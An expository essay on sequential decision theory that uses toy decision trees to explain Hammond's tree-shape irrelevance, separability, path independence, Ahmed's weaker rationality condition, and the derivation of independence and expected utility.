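# Should the order in which options are offered change what an agent chooses?

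## The question, illustrated with a sweater, a wrench and a snack

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The textbook theory deals with a single choice at one moment, in which the agent picks one option from a table. But many choices are made in stages. A tenant turns down one flat before seeing the next, and a committee strikes names off a list before it votes on the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls the first kind of problem static and the second sequential, and reports a good deal of controversy over how the two relate. Does a sequence of choices pose the same problem as a single choice among everything the sequence could lead to?

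In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), the economist Peter Hammond proposed that only what an agent can end up with should matter, however the choices along the way are arranged. He derived much of orthodox decision theory from this idea and a few further premises.

### Four trees with the same three things

Suppose a host offers an agent a sweater, a wrench and a snack, and the agent will take home exactly one of them. In Tree A, the host offers all three at once. In Tree B, the host offers the sweater first, and if the agent refuses it, the agent chooses between the wrench and the snack. Trees C and D work the same way as Tree B, except that Tree C starts with the snack and Tree D starts with the wrench. The agent knows from the beginning which tree it is in.

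A diagram like this is called a decision tree. It has choice points, chance events in more complicated cases, and an outcome at the end of every branch. Here, each outcome is one of the presents. With three items, there are only three possible orders if one is offered first and the other two are then offered together. With ten items, offered one at a time until two remain, there are 1,814,400.

Ahmed's *Rational choice* represents a choice point as the set of things the agent can move to next. Tree A is {sweater, wrench, snack}, and Tree B is {sweater, {wrench, snack}}. Without their inner brackets, all four trees are the same set.

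A plan lists what the agent would do at every choice point it might reach. Tree A has three plans, one for each present. Trees B, C and D have four each, because a plan must cover the second choice even if the agent means to accept the first offer. "Take the sweater, but if I somehow refused it, take the snack" is a different plan from "take the sweater, but if I somehow refused it, take the wrench", though both lead to the sweater.

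A choice function C picks out, from each set S of available outcomes, the subset C(S) that the agent finds acceptable. For an agent who ranks sweater over wrench over snack, C({sweater, wrench, snack}) is {sweater} and C({wrench, snack}) is {wrench}. The acceptable set may have several members, since an agent may be happy with either of two presents, but it can't be empty. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, quotes Kenneth Arrow, "Abstention from a decision cannot exist", and adds that where abstaining is possible, it is one more option. If our agent could leave with nothing, "nothing" would be a fourth outcome.

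In Tree C, the host first offers the snack to the agent with that ranking. The value of refusing depends entirely on what the agent would choose next, so it reasons backward from the second choice. There it would choose the sweater over the wrench. Refusing the snack therefore gets it the sweater, which it prefers, so it refuses. In Tree D it refuses the wrench for the same reason. In Tree B the host offers the sweater first, and refusing would lead the agent to the wrench, so it accepts the sweater.

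This method is called working backward, or backward induction. According to Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, it assumes that the agent knows the whole tree and knows its own preferences well enough to predict what it will do later. The method gives the same present every time here because the ranking has a top. Preferences that run in a circle have no top, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

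| Tree | First offer | After a refusal | Agent who ranks sweater over wrench over snack and looks ahead | Agent who takes the first thing that is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all three together | – | sweater | any of the three |
| B | sweater | wrench or snack | sweater | sweater |
| C | snack | sweater or wrench | sweater | snack |
| D | wrench | sweater or snack | sweater | wrench |

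The agent in the last column accepts the first present that meets its standard, and all three do. This habit is common and can look sensible. Sergio Tenenbaum describes buying shoes in the second shop he enters. A friend points out that Toronto has dozens more shoe shops, that one of them very probably sells a nicer pair for less, and that he still has time to return these. He replies that the shoes are good enough.

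But the shoe buyer has excuses that the agent in Tree C lacks. He doesn't know what the other shops stock, and walking round them would take up his afternoon. The agent knows it can get the sweater just by refusing the snack. If it prefers the sweater, it gives up something it wanted more by taking the snack. But if it is content with any of the three, it is much harder to say what has gone wrong.

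### Tree-shape irrelevance, and a weaker version

Hammond's principle, under the name tree-shape irrelevance, says that two trees with the same outcomes (or, once chance comes in, the same lotteries over outcomes) should lead to the same ones being acceptable. Ahmed puts the version without chance into symbols. Let T\* be the set of outcomes at the ends of a tree T, and let C\*(T) be the outcomes that acceptable choices within T can lead to. Then whenever T\* = S\*, the principle requires C\*(T) = C\*(S). Tree A is nothing but the set of outcomes laid out flat, so there is an equivalent and handier formula:

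C\*(T) = C(T\*), for every tree T.

The condition is that, by moving through the tree, the agent can end up with any option it would have accepted from the flat set, and no others. An agent that ranks the presents meets this condition. An agent that takes the first good-enough present does not, because it would accept any of the three from Tree A but can only get the sweater from Tree B.

Ahmed thinks that requiring "everything" is too strong. He imagines a search committee with three suitable candidates, a, b and c. Human resources insists that the committee eliminate one candidate before choosing between the other two. The committee always eliminates whoever comes last in the alphabet and then picks at random. Candidate c would have been acceptable in a direct choice among all three but can never get the job, so the committee violates Hammond's principle. Yet the committee only wanted somebody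 suitable, and it still achieves that. Its procedure may have been unfair to c, but fairness was not one of its aims. Ahmed would therefore keep only half of the formula, C\*(T) ⊆ C(T\*), which requires that an agent's choices never lead it to an outcome it would have rejected if all the options had been available at once.

That seems right when the agent really is indifferent, as an agent content with any present is. But it doesn't excuse an agent who would reject the snack in Tree A and still goes home with it from Tree C, which Hammond and Ahmed both count as a failure. They disagree about ties, and Ahmed's half of the formula supports far fewer theorems.

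### Two other conditions that are easy to confuse with it

Tree-shape irrelevance compares one tree with another. Separability concerns a single choice point inside a tree, and requires that what is acceptable there depend only on what the agent can still reach from it. Hammond calls this "consistency in subtrees" and lists it as a separate premise. If the part of the tree that still lies ahead is treated as a fresh problem, the same choices should be acceptable. An agent has dynamic consistency if it later carries out the plan it judged best at the start.

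An agent that prefers the middle of a price range shows that these differ. The sweater is the most expensive present and the snack is the cheapest, so the agent chooses the wrench when offered all three. When offered only two presents, it has no middle option and chooses the more expensive one.

At the start of Tree C, this agent considers all three presents and judges it best to refuse the snack and then take the wrench. After it refuses the snack, only the sweater and the wrench remain, and if it considers just those two, it takes the sweater. The agent then satisfies separability, because it treats the remaining choice exactly as it would treat a fresh offer of sweater or wrench. But it violates dynamic consistency, because it drops its plan, and tree-shape irrelevance, because it would have taken the wrench in Tree A.

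Suppose instead that the agent remembers the snack and takes the wrench as planned. It now gets the wrench from all four trees, and both dynamic consistency and tree-shape irrelevance hold. But separability fails, because a snack the agent can no longer have affects its choice between two other things.

The remaining case is the agent that accepts the first good-enough present. It satisfies dynamic consistency because it never abandons a plan, and separability because it treats the rest of a tree as it would a new tree. Yet it ends up with a different present in each of Trees B, C and D.

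The three conditions are not wholly independent, however, because tree-shape irrelevance implies dynamic consistency, at least for outcomes. Tree A leaves no gap between planning and doing, so an agent who always ends up with something it would have taken from the flat set ends up with something it judged best at the start. Tree-shape irrelevance doesn't imply separability, as the agent who remembers the snack shows, so Hammond has to assume separability as well.

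"Consequentialism" has three different meanings here. Hammond uses it to mean tree-shape irrelevance. When the economist Mark Machina criticised consequentialism in 1989, he meant separability, the practice of treating the part of the tree still ahead as a new tree. In ethics the word names a moral theory, on which the rightness of an act depends on how good its consequences are. *Consequentialism in Dynamic Games* defines the term as the assumption that a person evaluates an act solely by its possible consequences, and for details cites Hammond, Machina and an overview by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, which concerns the moral theory. Yet the agent who wants the middle present and sticks to its plan is a consequentialist by Hammond's test but not by Machina's. And a thief who ranks his loot by resale value and always looks ahead can pass both tests without any moral consequentialist approving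 of him.

### When the agent expects to change its mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) collects cases in which each choice looks sensible when the agent makes it, but the series of choices serves the agent badly. Tree B can produce such a case if the agent at first wants the wrench most, then the sweater, then the snack, but is hungry by the second choice and then wants the snack most.

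A naive agent ignores the coming change, refuses the sweater in order to get the wrench, and ends up with the snack. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would grab the snack, so it takes the sweater while it can. A resolute agent refuses the sweater and then takes the wrench, hungry or not, because that was the plan. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* credits the second approach to Strotz, who called it consistent planning, and the term "resolute" to McClennen.

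The standard illustration is Homer's Ulysses, whose decision tree has the same shape as Tree B. Having the crew tie him to the mast corresponds to the sweater, since he gets home but with some humiliation. If he sails past the sirens unrestrained, he faces a second choice between staying on their island (the snack) and sailing home with his dignity intact (the wrench). He would most like to sail home with his dignity intact, but he foresees that he won't do so once he hears the singing, so he makes the sophisticated choice and picks the mast. Defenders of resolute choice mostly don't recommend it to someone in his position, because the song changes what he wants. They recommend it for agents whose attitudes don't change, and even for those agents the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that choosing against one's present preferences makes sense.

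### What the principle does not cover

Tree-shape irrelevance still allows timing to matter in some cases. Dmitri Gallow defends a similar but more cautious principle that states its conditions explicitly. Suppose an agent may permissibly choose something other than X from the full set of options. If it must instead either take X or go on to choose among the rest, it may permissibly decline X, provided it is certain that it will keep its desires and its rationality and learn nothing unexpected. So an agent who may take the sweater in Tree A may pass up the wrench in Tree D. The principle doesn't cover the hungry agent, because its desires change between the offers.

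In Trees B, C and D, a present that the agent refuses is gone for good, but this doesn't limit the agent at the start, when all three are still available. If the host may lose patience, however, and one refusal in ten ends the evening with no present at all, then refusing the snack in Tree C gives the agent a 90% chance of a sweater and a 10% chance of nothing. Tree A still contains a certain sweater. The two trees no longer lead to the same outcomes, so the principle doesn't require the same behaviour in both.

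Waiting can also cost money. If every refusal costs fifty cents, an agent who waits until the end of Tree C gets a sweater less fifty cents, and one with only a slight preference for sweaters might reasonably settle for the snack. Hammond's rule for such cases is that anything that ought to affect the decision belongs in the description of the outcome, and he would include regret and even the decision process itself. A serious worry is that a principle that permits so much redescription may no longer rule anything out.

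An agent can also gain options by learning something between choices. Suppose that in Tree D the agent looks out of the window after refusing the wrench and sees whether it is raining. It can now follow a plan that was not available in Tree A, which is to take the sweater if it is wet and the snack if it is dry. Hammond's trees can represent this because, besides choice points, they contain points at which a chance event or some unknown fact about the world is settled. He then compares trees by the lotteries they make available.

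Surprises are harder to account for. Any tree an agent can draw is limited, and Hammond leaves for later work the consequences that the agent could not have predicted from its tree. An agent who turns down the sweater with no idea that a wrench and a snack are coming is not in Tree B in the sense that matters here.

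## Proofs without chance: when the order of offers yields a ranking

Suppose the agent prefers the sweater to the wrench, the wrench to the snack, and the snack to the sweater. These preferences are circular, but the agent can still work backward through a tree, because at each step it only has to compare two presents.

In Tree B the host offers the sweater first. If the agent refused, it would go on to take the wrench over the snack, so its first choice is between the sweater and the wrench, and it takes the sweater. In Tree C the snack comes first. A refusal would lead to the sweater, and the agent prefers the snack. In Tree D the wrench comes first. A refusal would lead to the snack, and the agent prefers the wrench. The agent takes the first present offered in each tree, so whoever arranges the offers decides which present it gets.

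Such an agent may even pay to have the offers rearranged. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes three boxes, A, B and C, and a predictor who is right 80% of the time. If the predictor expected the agent to take A, he put $100 in B and a bill for $100 in C. If he expected B, he put the $100 in C and the bill in A, and if he expected C, he put the $100 in A and the bill in B. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what the agent expects it to bring about. On that theory, when only two boxes are available, B is worth $70 more than A, C is worth $70 more than B, and A is worth $70 more than C. The agent takes A if A comes first and B if B comes first. It will therefore pay $60 to have B come first, although it could have refused A and then taken B for free.

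Gallow accepts that the agent will do this, and compares it to a tragedy of the commons inside one person. But he denies that it violates his own cautious principle about refusing an offer. Adding C to a choice between A and B gives the agent a new reason to favour A, since A is better than C and C is better than B. So, in his sense, the choice between two boxes is not part of the choice among three. This preserves the principle, but only by exempting agents with circular preferences, and one might have hoped the principle would rule them out.

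The best-known argument against circular preferences is the money pump. The agent starts with the sweater, and on each of three mornings it can pay one cent to swap what it holds: the sweater for the snack, the snack for the wrench, or the wrench for the sweater. In Wlodek Rabinowicz's version, which *Rational choice* sets out, the agent knows about all three mornings in advance. It reasons backward from the last morning, accepts every swap, and ends up with the sweater it started with and three cents less.

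In *Rationality in Economics*, Hammond thinks the money pump proves too little. The agent loses a lot only if it would pay at least some fixed amount for every swap. The pump also concerns preferences between pairs of options, so it doesn't show why choices from larger menus should follow those preferences. Hammond's own argument covers menus of any finite size.

### From two premises to a ranking

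Let S be a menu of outcomes and M a smaller menu inside it. We can build a tree in which the agent first either takes a member of S outside M, after which there are no more choices, or enters a branch where it chooses freely from M. If S is the three presents and M is the wrench and the snack, this is Tree B.

1. The outcomes of this tree are exactly the members of S. By tree-shape irrelevance, the agent may end up with anything in C(S) and nothing else.
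2. Once the agent is on the branch, only M is left. By separability, what it may take there is exactly C(M).
3. Suppose something in M belongs to C(S). By step 1 the agent may end up with it, and the only way to get it is through the branch. So the agent may enter the branch.
4. Since it may enter the branch, the members of M that it may end up with are exactly those in C(M). By step 1 they are also exactly the members of M that are in C(S).

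The conclusion is that

C(M) = C(S) ∩ M, whenever C(S) ∩ M is not empty.

If nothing in M is acceptable from S, the agent never enters the branch, and the proof implies nothing about C(M).

This is Kenneth Arrow's condition, from 1959. When a menu shrinks and at least one acceptable option survives, the acceptable options on the smaller menu are exactly those that were acceptable before and are still available. The proof also assumes that the agent has acceptable choices in every finite tree, a premise Hammond calls unrestricted domain. But it uses very little of this premise, because its trees have at most two stages.

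Arrow's condition amounts to choosing by a ranking. Option x counts as at least as good as y if the agent would accept x when x and y are the only options. The agent must accept something from every pair, so the ranking is complete, meaning that it compares any two options.

The relation "at least as good as" must also be transitive. Suppose the sweater is at least as good as the wrench, and the wrench is at least as good as the snack. The agent must accept something when offered all three. If it accepts the snack, Arrow's condition, applied to the wrench and the snack, implies that it also accepts the wrench. If it accepts the wrench, the same step with the sweater and the wrench implies that it also accepts the sweater. So in every case it accepts the sweater from all three. By Arrow's condition again, it accepts the sweater when the only other option is the snack, so the sweater is at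 least as good as the snack. Similar reasoning shows that, from any menu, the agent accepts exactly those options that are at least as good as everything else on it.

Circular preferences can't satisfy the condition. If the agent accepts the sweater when offered all three presents, it should also accept the sweater when offered only the sweater and the snack, but it doesn't. The wrench fails in the same way when paired with the sweater, as does the snack when paired with the wrench.

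Economists already knew that transitivity guarantees a final choice independent of the path to it. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, quote Arrow making this point in 1963. The proof above goes in the opposite direction and derives transitivity from path independence and separability.

These premises imply only that the agent has a ranking. Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, calls this a complete characterisation, because an agent with any ranking can satisfy the premises by working backward through the tree. Even someone who ranks frostbite above a sweater can satisfy them. Hammond admits that such behaviour can be clearly irrational, and he regards the result as a test of consistency that needs supplementing. When the trees contain chance events, the same premises imply more, including the independence axiom.

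### Why tree-shape irrelevance is not enough

Tree-shape irrelevance by itself doesn't restrict what an agent chooses from a flat menu. Suppose the agent with circular preferences accepts only the sweater from a menu of all three presents. Suppose it also remembers every offer and acts to get the sweater whenever all three are on offer. In Tree D it refuses the wrench and then takes the sweater over the snack, although it would have taken the snack if the host had only ever offered those two. It gets the sweater from all four trees, as tree-shape irrelevance requires, but its preferences are still circular.

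This trick works for any choice function. At the start of a tree, the agent notes which reachable outcomes it would accept from a flat menu. From then on, it accepts every route to one of those outcomes and no other route. This violates separability, so step 2 of the proof fails.

Separability alone is no better, since the agent with circular preferences that takes whatever comes first satisfies it.

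Much therefore depends on whether it is reasonable to demand separability. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, calls it almost tautological. An agent at a choice point faces only the rest of the tree, and he thinks an earlier recommendation carries no force if it conflicts with what the agent would now do. He would even allow separability to be true by definition, so that behaviour at a choice point means behaviour in the tree that begins there. Ahmed's set notation has this effect, because it represents two choice points with the same future as the same set, so C can't treat them differently.

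But a definition can't settle whether an agent that wanted the middle-priced present ought to forget about the snack after refusing it. Hammond makes an exception for resolutions. If it matters that the agent resolved to do something, he would count the resolution, and whether the agent kept it, as part of the outcome.

He gives a better argument while discussing agents who can't rank some of their options. If refused options still count, the agent also has to ask what it passed up before the tree began, since the tree may be the last part of a much larger one. A resolute agent could answer that only the options it had when it made its plan count. But then two agents with the same preferences and the same remaining options may choose differently just because one started planning earlier. I doubt this would trouble a defender of resolute choice much, since plans are supposed to affect what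 an agent chooses.

### Plott's path independence

Hammond's principle grew out of an idea about collective decisions. When Arrow argued that a society should rank its options, he appealed to the thought that a decision taken in several stages should not depend on the route. Plott (1973) studied this idea as a condition on choice functions, under the name path independence:

C(M ∪ N) = C(C(M) ∪ C(N)).

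Here M and N are any two menus. Suppose the agent picks the acceptable options from each menu, and then picks the acceptable ones from among those. The result must be the same as if it had considered all the options at once, so how the options are divided between menus should not affect the final choice.

Circular preferences violate this condition too. If the wrench and the snack meet in a heat, the wrench wins and then loses to the sweater. If the sweater and the wrench meet, the sweater wins and then loses to the snack. The present that sits out the heat always wins. It corresponds to the one the host offers first in Trees B, C and D.

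Yet path independence doesn't imply a ranking. Suppose the agent prefers the sweater to the wrench, but accepts either present when the choice is between the snack and one of the others. From all three it accepts the sweater and the snack. If it first chooses between the wrench and the snack in a heat, it accepts both, then rejects the wrench in the final because the sweater is available. Every other way of arranging the heats gives the same result, so the agent satisfies path independence. But it has no ranking, because in a ranking the sweater and the wrench would have to tie with each other if both tied with the snack.

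In Tree B, if the agent may refuse the sweater to get the snack, it then chooses between the snack and the wrench, and would accept either. It may therefore end up with the wrench, which it would have rejected from the full menu. A present refused in a tree is gone, whereas Plott's procedure would keep the sweater available in the final. Hammond prefers trees for the related reason that an agent moving through one makes a sequence of real decisions.

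### Ahmed's weaker demand

Arrow's condition combines two conditions, alpha and beta, that economists usually state separately. In both, M is a smaller menu inside S.

- **Alpha:** if x is in M and in C(S), then x is in C(M). An acceptable option never becomes unacceptable because other options disappear.
- **Beta:** if x and y are both in C(M), and y is in C(S), then x is in C(S). If two options are both acceptable from a small menu, a larger menu can't make one of them unacceptable and leave the other acceptable.

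The agent that satisfies path independence without having a ranking satisfies alpha but violates beta. It accepts both the wrench and the snack when those are the only options, but accepts the snack and not the wrench when the sweater is also available.

Ahmed thinks that rationality requires neither condition. He defines rational choice using only half of Hammond's formula, C\*(T) ⊆ C(T\*). This weaker formula allows circular preferences again, so dropping the other half matters more than it did with the search committee, where it looked like a minor point about ties.

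Suppose the agent with circular preferences would accept either the sweater or the wrench when choosing among all three presents. It then needs to avoid only the snack. In Tree B it can take the sweater, or refuse it and take the wrench. In Tree C it refuses the snack and then takes the sweater. In Tree D it takes the wrench, because a refusal would lead to the snack. It never ends up with anything it would have rejected at the start, so it is rational by Ahmed's definition. But it violates alpha, because it accepts the wrench when all three presents are available but rejects it when the sweater is the only alternative.

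This agent reasons differently from the one that always took the first present. In Tree C, the earlier agent compared the snack with the sweater as if nothing else had ever been available, so it took the snack. The new agent asks which of the two is acceptable given everything it can still reach. Ahmed calls this holistic reasoning. The two methods agree for an agent that satisfies alpha and beta, so the difference is easy to overlook.

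He also gives a general test that uses only choices from flat menus. An agent passes if, however a menu is divided into groups, with overlaps allowed, there is at least one group from which it would take only things that are acceptable from the whole menu. An agent that passes always has a safe first move. The agent above passes because every division has a group that contains the wrench. Any such group is safe, since the agent takes either the wrench or the sweater from it.

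If the same agent would accept only the sweater from the full menu of three, it fails the test, because its first move in Tree D leads either to the wrench or, after a refusal, to the snack. It would accept neither from the full menu. So for Ahmed the problem is how the circle fits with what the agent would accept from that menu, not the circle itself.

He takes his moral example of a reasonable violation of beta from Joe Horton. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child, or save both, and your arms will be crushed whether you save one or both. Many people think that you may do nothing or save both, but that it would be wrong to save only one. If saving both were impossible, however, it would be permissible either to do nothing or to save one. Someone who accepts all and only the permissible acts therefore violates beta but is still rational by Ahmed's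 definition.

| Agent | Accepts from all three | Alpha | Beta | Path independence | Ahmed's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks sweater over wrench over snack | sweater | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Circular preferences | sweater or wrench | no | yes | no | yes |
| Circular preferences | sweater | no | yes | no | no |
| Prefers sweater to wrench, accepts snack alongside either | sweater or snack | yes | no | yes | yes |
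| Wants the middle price, or the dearer of two | wrench | no | yes | no | no |

Only the agent in the first row satisfies Arrow's condition. The agent in the last row fails Ahmed's test because it violates a third condition, gamma, which his definition does imply. Under gamma, an option that is acceptable from each of several menus is also acceptable from all of them combined. This agent would take the sweater over the wrench and over the snack, but it rejects the sweater when all three are offered. Amartya Sen's examples of choosers who respond to the menu, some of which look quite sensible, raise the same kind of difficulty.

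### Why Ahmed stops there

Ahmed wants a theory of rationality that gives irrational people a reason to change, one they can recognise as a reason. His definition does this. Suppose a guest at a party would choose one glass of wine out of none, one or two, but always takes the larger amount when he has only two to choose from. The host offers a first glass and then a second. If the guest accepts the first, he will also accept the second, so he ends up with none or two. Someone can point out to him that only his own choices are stopping him from getting what he wants. If he has any foresight, he will ask the host beforehand to limit him to one.

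Nobody can make this speech to an agent that satisfies the definition, because whatever tree the agent faces, it gets something it would have accepted from the full menu. A critic may find it strange that the agent accepts ice cream or fruit while cheese is available but refuses ice cream once the cheese is gone. Ahmed agrees, but he thinks the critic has no grounds left for objecting once the agent replies that it always ends up satisfied. So he claims that his definition is the strongest condition that nobody can violate without going wrong by their own standards.

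A puzzle from Quinn shows why this is attractive. Once a week for a hundred weeks, a man can accept $10,000 in exchange for a permanent increase in pain too small to notice. Each time, he prefers the money. If he always accepts, he ends up a millionaire in constant agony, which he would never have chosen from the full range of 101 possible results. These preferences violate alpha, because he would reject any earlier stopping point he would accept from the full range if the only alternative were the next one. On the usual theory his preferences are therefore irrational, though they seem quite natural. On Ahmed's view he can keep them, provided he refuses the money at some point.

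I find this persuasive about the man in Quinn's puzzle but less so about the money pump. Ahmed advises the agent with the sweater to refuse the first swap, since it would be happy with anything except the sweater minus three cents. But that advice depends on the agent rejecting the sweater minus three cents from the full menu. If it would accept that option from the full menu, then under the definition it does nothing wrong by making all three swaps, even though it prefers the sweater alone to the sweater minus three cents. Ahmed accepts this, arguing that a preference between two things doesn't show what is worth choosing from four. An agent that could have kept its three cents by doing nothing might reasonably disagree.

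Ahmed's argument also assumes that a person can be talked out of any irrationality without new information. He calls this assumption open to question and doesn't defend it. Someone who thinks a person can be both irrational and immune to persuasion has no reason to stop where Ahmed does, and could still demand alpha, beta and the ranking that follows from them.

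## Proofs with chance: from tree shape to expected utility

In the trees so far, the agent always knew what each move would lead to. If a tree includes chance events, such as coin tosses or the weather, a plan leads to a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. For example, a lottery might give a 50% chance of the sweater and a 50% chance of the snack.

Under orthodox decision theory, an agent should choose a lottery with the highest expected utility. Each outcome has a numerical utility, and a lottery's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. The usual derivations of this rule assume the independence axiom, according to which an agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't change when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. The axiom has many critics, but Hammond proved in 1988 that an agent who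 satisfies tree-shape irrelevance and separability in every finite tree also satisfies independence. Critics of independence therefore have to reject at least one of those premises.

### The premises, with chance included

The theorem is about what Hammond calls a behaviour norm, a rule that picks out at least one acceptable move at every choice point of every tree. His unrestricted domain contains every logically possible finite tree, with any outcome at the end of any branch. The separability condition needs no change when trees include chance nodes.

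To apply tree-shape irrelevance, we first work out which lotteries a tree offers, going from the ends of the branches back to the start. At a choice point, the agent can get any lottery that one of its moves makes available. At a chance event, it can get any mixture that takes one available lottery from each branch and weights it by the probability of that branch. The lotteries available at the start make up T\*, and the principle is still C\*(T) = C(T\*).

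This calculation multiplies the probabilities along each branch, so winning the sweater by tossing two heads counts as the same lottery as winning it by drawing the one marked card from four. An agent that enjoys the suspense of a second toss can satisfy the principle only if the suspense is counted as part of the outcome.

### A coin toss before or after the choice

Suppose the host tosses a fair coin. In Tree E, the agent gets the snack if the coin lands tails, and chooses between the sweater and the wrench if it lands heads. In Tree F, the agent chooses between two tickets before the toss. Both tickets give the snack on tails, but on heads the sweater ticket gives the sweater and the wrench ticket gives the wrench.

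Take an agent that accepts only the sweater from a simple choice between the sweater and the wrench.

1. By unrestricted domain, the norm covers Tree E, Tree F and the simple choice.
2. After heads in Tree E, only the choice between the sweater and the wrench lies ahead. By separability, the agent accepts only the sweater there.
3. After tails, the agent has nothing to choose. So the only lottery it may end up with from Tree E is a 50% chance of the sweater and a 50% chance of the snack.
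4. Tree E offers two lotteries, and Tree F offers the same two. By tree-shape irrelevance, the agent accepts only the sweater ticket in Tree F.

If the agent would accept either present, the same steps show that it would accept either ticket, and if it would accept only the wrench, that it would accept only the wrench ticket. There are no other cases, so its ranking of the tickets always matches its ranking of the presents. The proof works just as well with a biased coin, and with lotteries in place of the three presents. For any lotteries p, q and r, and any α greater than 0 and no greater than 1,

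αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r if and only if p is at least as good as q.

An agent violates this if it prefers the sweater to the wrench but prefers the wrench ticket to the sweater ticket. In Tree E, it then breaks a premise whichever present it takes after heads. If it takes the sweater, it ends up with a lottery it would have rejected in Tree F, which violates tree-shape irrelevance. If it takes the wrench, it makes a different choice than it would if the host had offered only those two presents, which violates separability.

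The proof works only if heads has some chance of coming up. If the coin always landed tails, both plans for Tree E would lead to the snack for certain, so the agent would have to accept both. By separability, it would then accept either present in the simple choice too, and the same reasoning would make it indifferent between everything. Hammond avoids this by removing every zero-probability branch from his trees.

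### From independence to utilities and probabilities

In trees with known probabilities, the premises so far imply a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence, and nothing more. An agent with any such ranking can follow it through every finite tree.

Such an agent need not maximise expected utility. Suppose it prefers a sweater to a wrench and a wrench to a snack. It always prefers the lottery with the lower probability of a snack, and considers its chances of a sweater only to break ties. Hammond gives such rankings, called lexicographic, as a counterexample. No utilities can reproduce this ranking, because the agent would choose a guaranteed wrench over an almost certain sweater if the alternative to the sweater was a snack, however small the risk.

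A further premise, continuity, excludes the lexicographic agent. Continuity requires that if a move remains acceptable as the probabilities in a tree approach a limit, it must also be acceptable at the limit. Suppose one lottery gives the snack with a probability slightly above 10% and otherwise the sweater, while another gives the snack with a probability of exactly 10% and otherwise the wrench. The lexicographic agent accepts only the second lottery as long as the first gives the snack with a probability above 10%, however slightly. At exactly 10%, it accepts only the first.

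Hammond calls continuity a minor addition, but he also thinks lexicographic preferences seem relevant to ethical arguments about competing claims, such as whether enough headaches could ever outweigh a death. Someone who believes that no number of headaches could outweigh a death may well reject continuity and still accept everything before it.

With continuity, the agent maximises expected utility. Let the sweater have a utility of 1 and the snack a utility of 0. At some probability, the agent is indifferent between getting a wrench for sure and a lottery that gives the sweater with that probability and otherwise the snack. If this probability is 60%, the wrench has a utility of 0.6. By independence, the agent can replace the wrench on its ticket with that lottery and be no better or worse off. The wrench ticket is therefore worth as much as a 30% chance of a sweater and a 70% chance of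 a snack, and the agent would swap it for a 40% chance of a sweater.

Hammond's trees can also contain events without specified probabilities. If rain replaces heads in Trees E and F, the same four steps lead to a version of the sure-thing principle. When two options give the same thing if it stays dry, the agent's preference between them must match its preference between what they give if it rains.

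Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows what this excludes. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a $100 bet on red to one on black, but prefer a $100 bet on black or yellow to one on red or yellow. Suppose a ball is drawn and they first learn whether it is yellow. If it isn't, they choose between betting on red and betting on black. They face the same choice whether a yellow ball would have paid $100 or nothing, so separability requires them to choose the same colour in both cases. Tree-shape irrelevance then requires the bets they make in advance to match that choice. Holding both preferences is therefore inconsistent with the premises.

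Continuity then gives every combination of present and weather its own value, but these values don't show how likely the agent thinks rain is. Suppose that swapping a snack for a sweater adds three times as much value if it rains as if it stays dry. The agent may think rain is three times as likely as dry weather, or it may want a sweater more when it rains. Hammond therefore assumes state independence, which means that the agent ranks lotteries over presents the same way whatever the weather. He also assumes at least three outcomes, with no ties between them. If the factor of three applies to every swap of presents, he can assign the agent a 75% probability of rain.

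Even this doesn't quite rule out the other explanation. An agent that cares three times as much about all presents when it rains would still rank lotteries the same way in both kinds of weather. The 75% is the probability that fits its choices if it values presents on the same scale whatever the weather, but the agent may believe a different probability. Hammond says that Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage had already exchanged letters about such state-dependent values in 1971.

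| Premises | What follows |
|---|---|
| Tree-shape irrelevance and separability in every finite tree without chance | a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes |
| The same in trees with known probabilities | such a ranking of lotteries, satisfying independence |
| The same in trees that also contain events of unknown probability | the sure-thing principle as well |
| All of these and continuity | expected utility wherever the probabilities are known |
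| All of these, state independence and three outcomes without ties | subjective probabilities, updated by Bayes' rule |

### What the derived completeness shows

As in the trees without chance, completeness follows from requiring the agent to accept something from every pair, so the theorem doesn't show that a rational agent can compare any two options. Someone who has no idea how to compare a career in law with a career in music, and would accept either, therefore counts as indifferent between them.

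In August 2026, Anthony DiGiovanni commented on a forum post about *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. He objected that a result like this concerns only how one can represent an agent's behaviour, while he wanted to know whether an agent should have complete preferences when it compares its options. Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper, agreed with his reading of the result.

The theorem restricts how an agent with gaps in its preferences may behave, though DiGiovanni is right that it doesn't settle how the agent should deliberate. Suppose the person choosing between law and music would accept either career, and would still accept either if the law firm added a small bonus. They also prefer law with the bonus to law without it. Music can't then be exactly as good as both versions of law, because that would make the bonus worth nothing. These choices violate Arrow's condition,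 and they have the same pattern as those of the agent that preferred the sweater to the wrench but accepted the snack alongside either. Hammond's premises therefore require people to choose as if they had worked out how law compares with music, whether or not they have.

### Which premise to reject

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen divided the assumptions behind arguments like Hammond's into four conditions: dynamic consistency, separability, and two conditions on how the agent judges whole plans.

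- Simple reduction: if the agent makes all its choices at the start, it judges each plan by the lottery the plan leads to.
- Coincidence of normal and extensive form: the agent accepts a plan in a tree with later choices exactly when it would accept that plan if it had to commit to a whole plan at the start.

The agent that prefers the sweater to the wrench but the wrench ticket to the sweater ticket can't satisfy all four conditions. By simple reduction, it accepts only the wrench ticket in Tree F. By the coincidence condition, the only plan it accepts in Tree E is to take the wrench after heads. By dynamic consistency, it still accepts only the wrench when the coin has landed heads, but by separability, it accepts only the sweater at that point.

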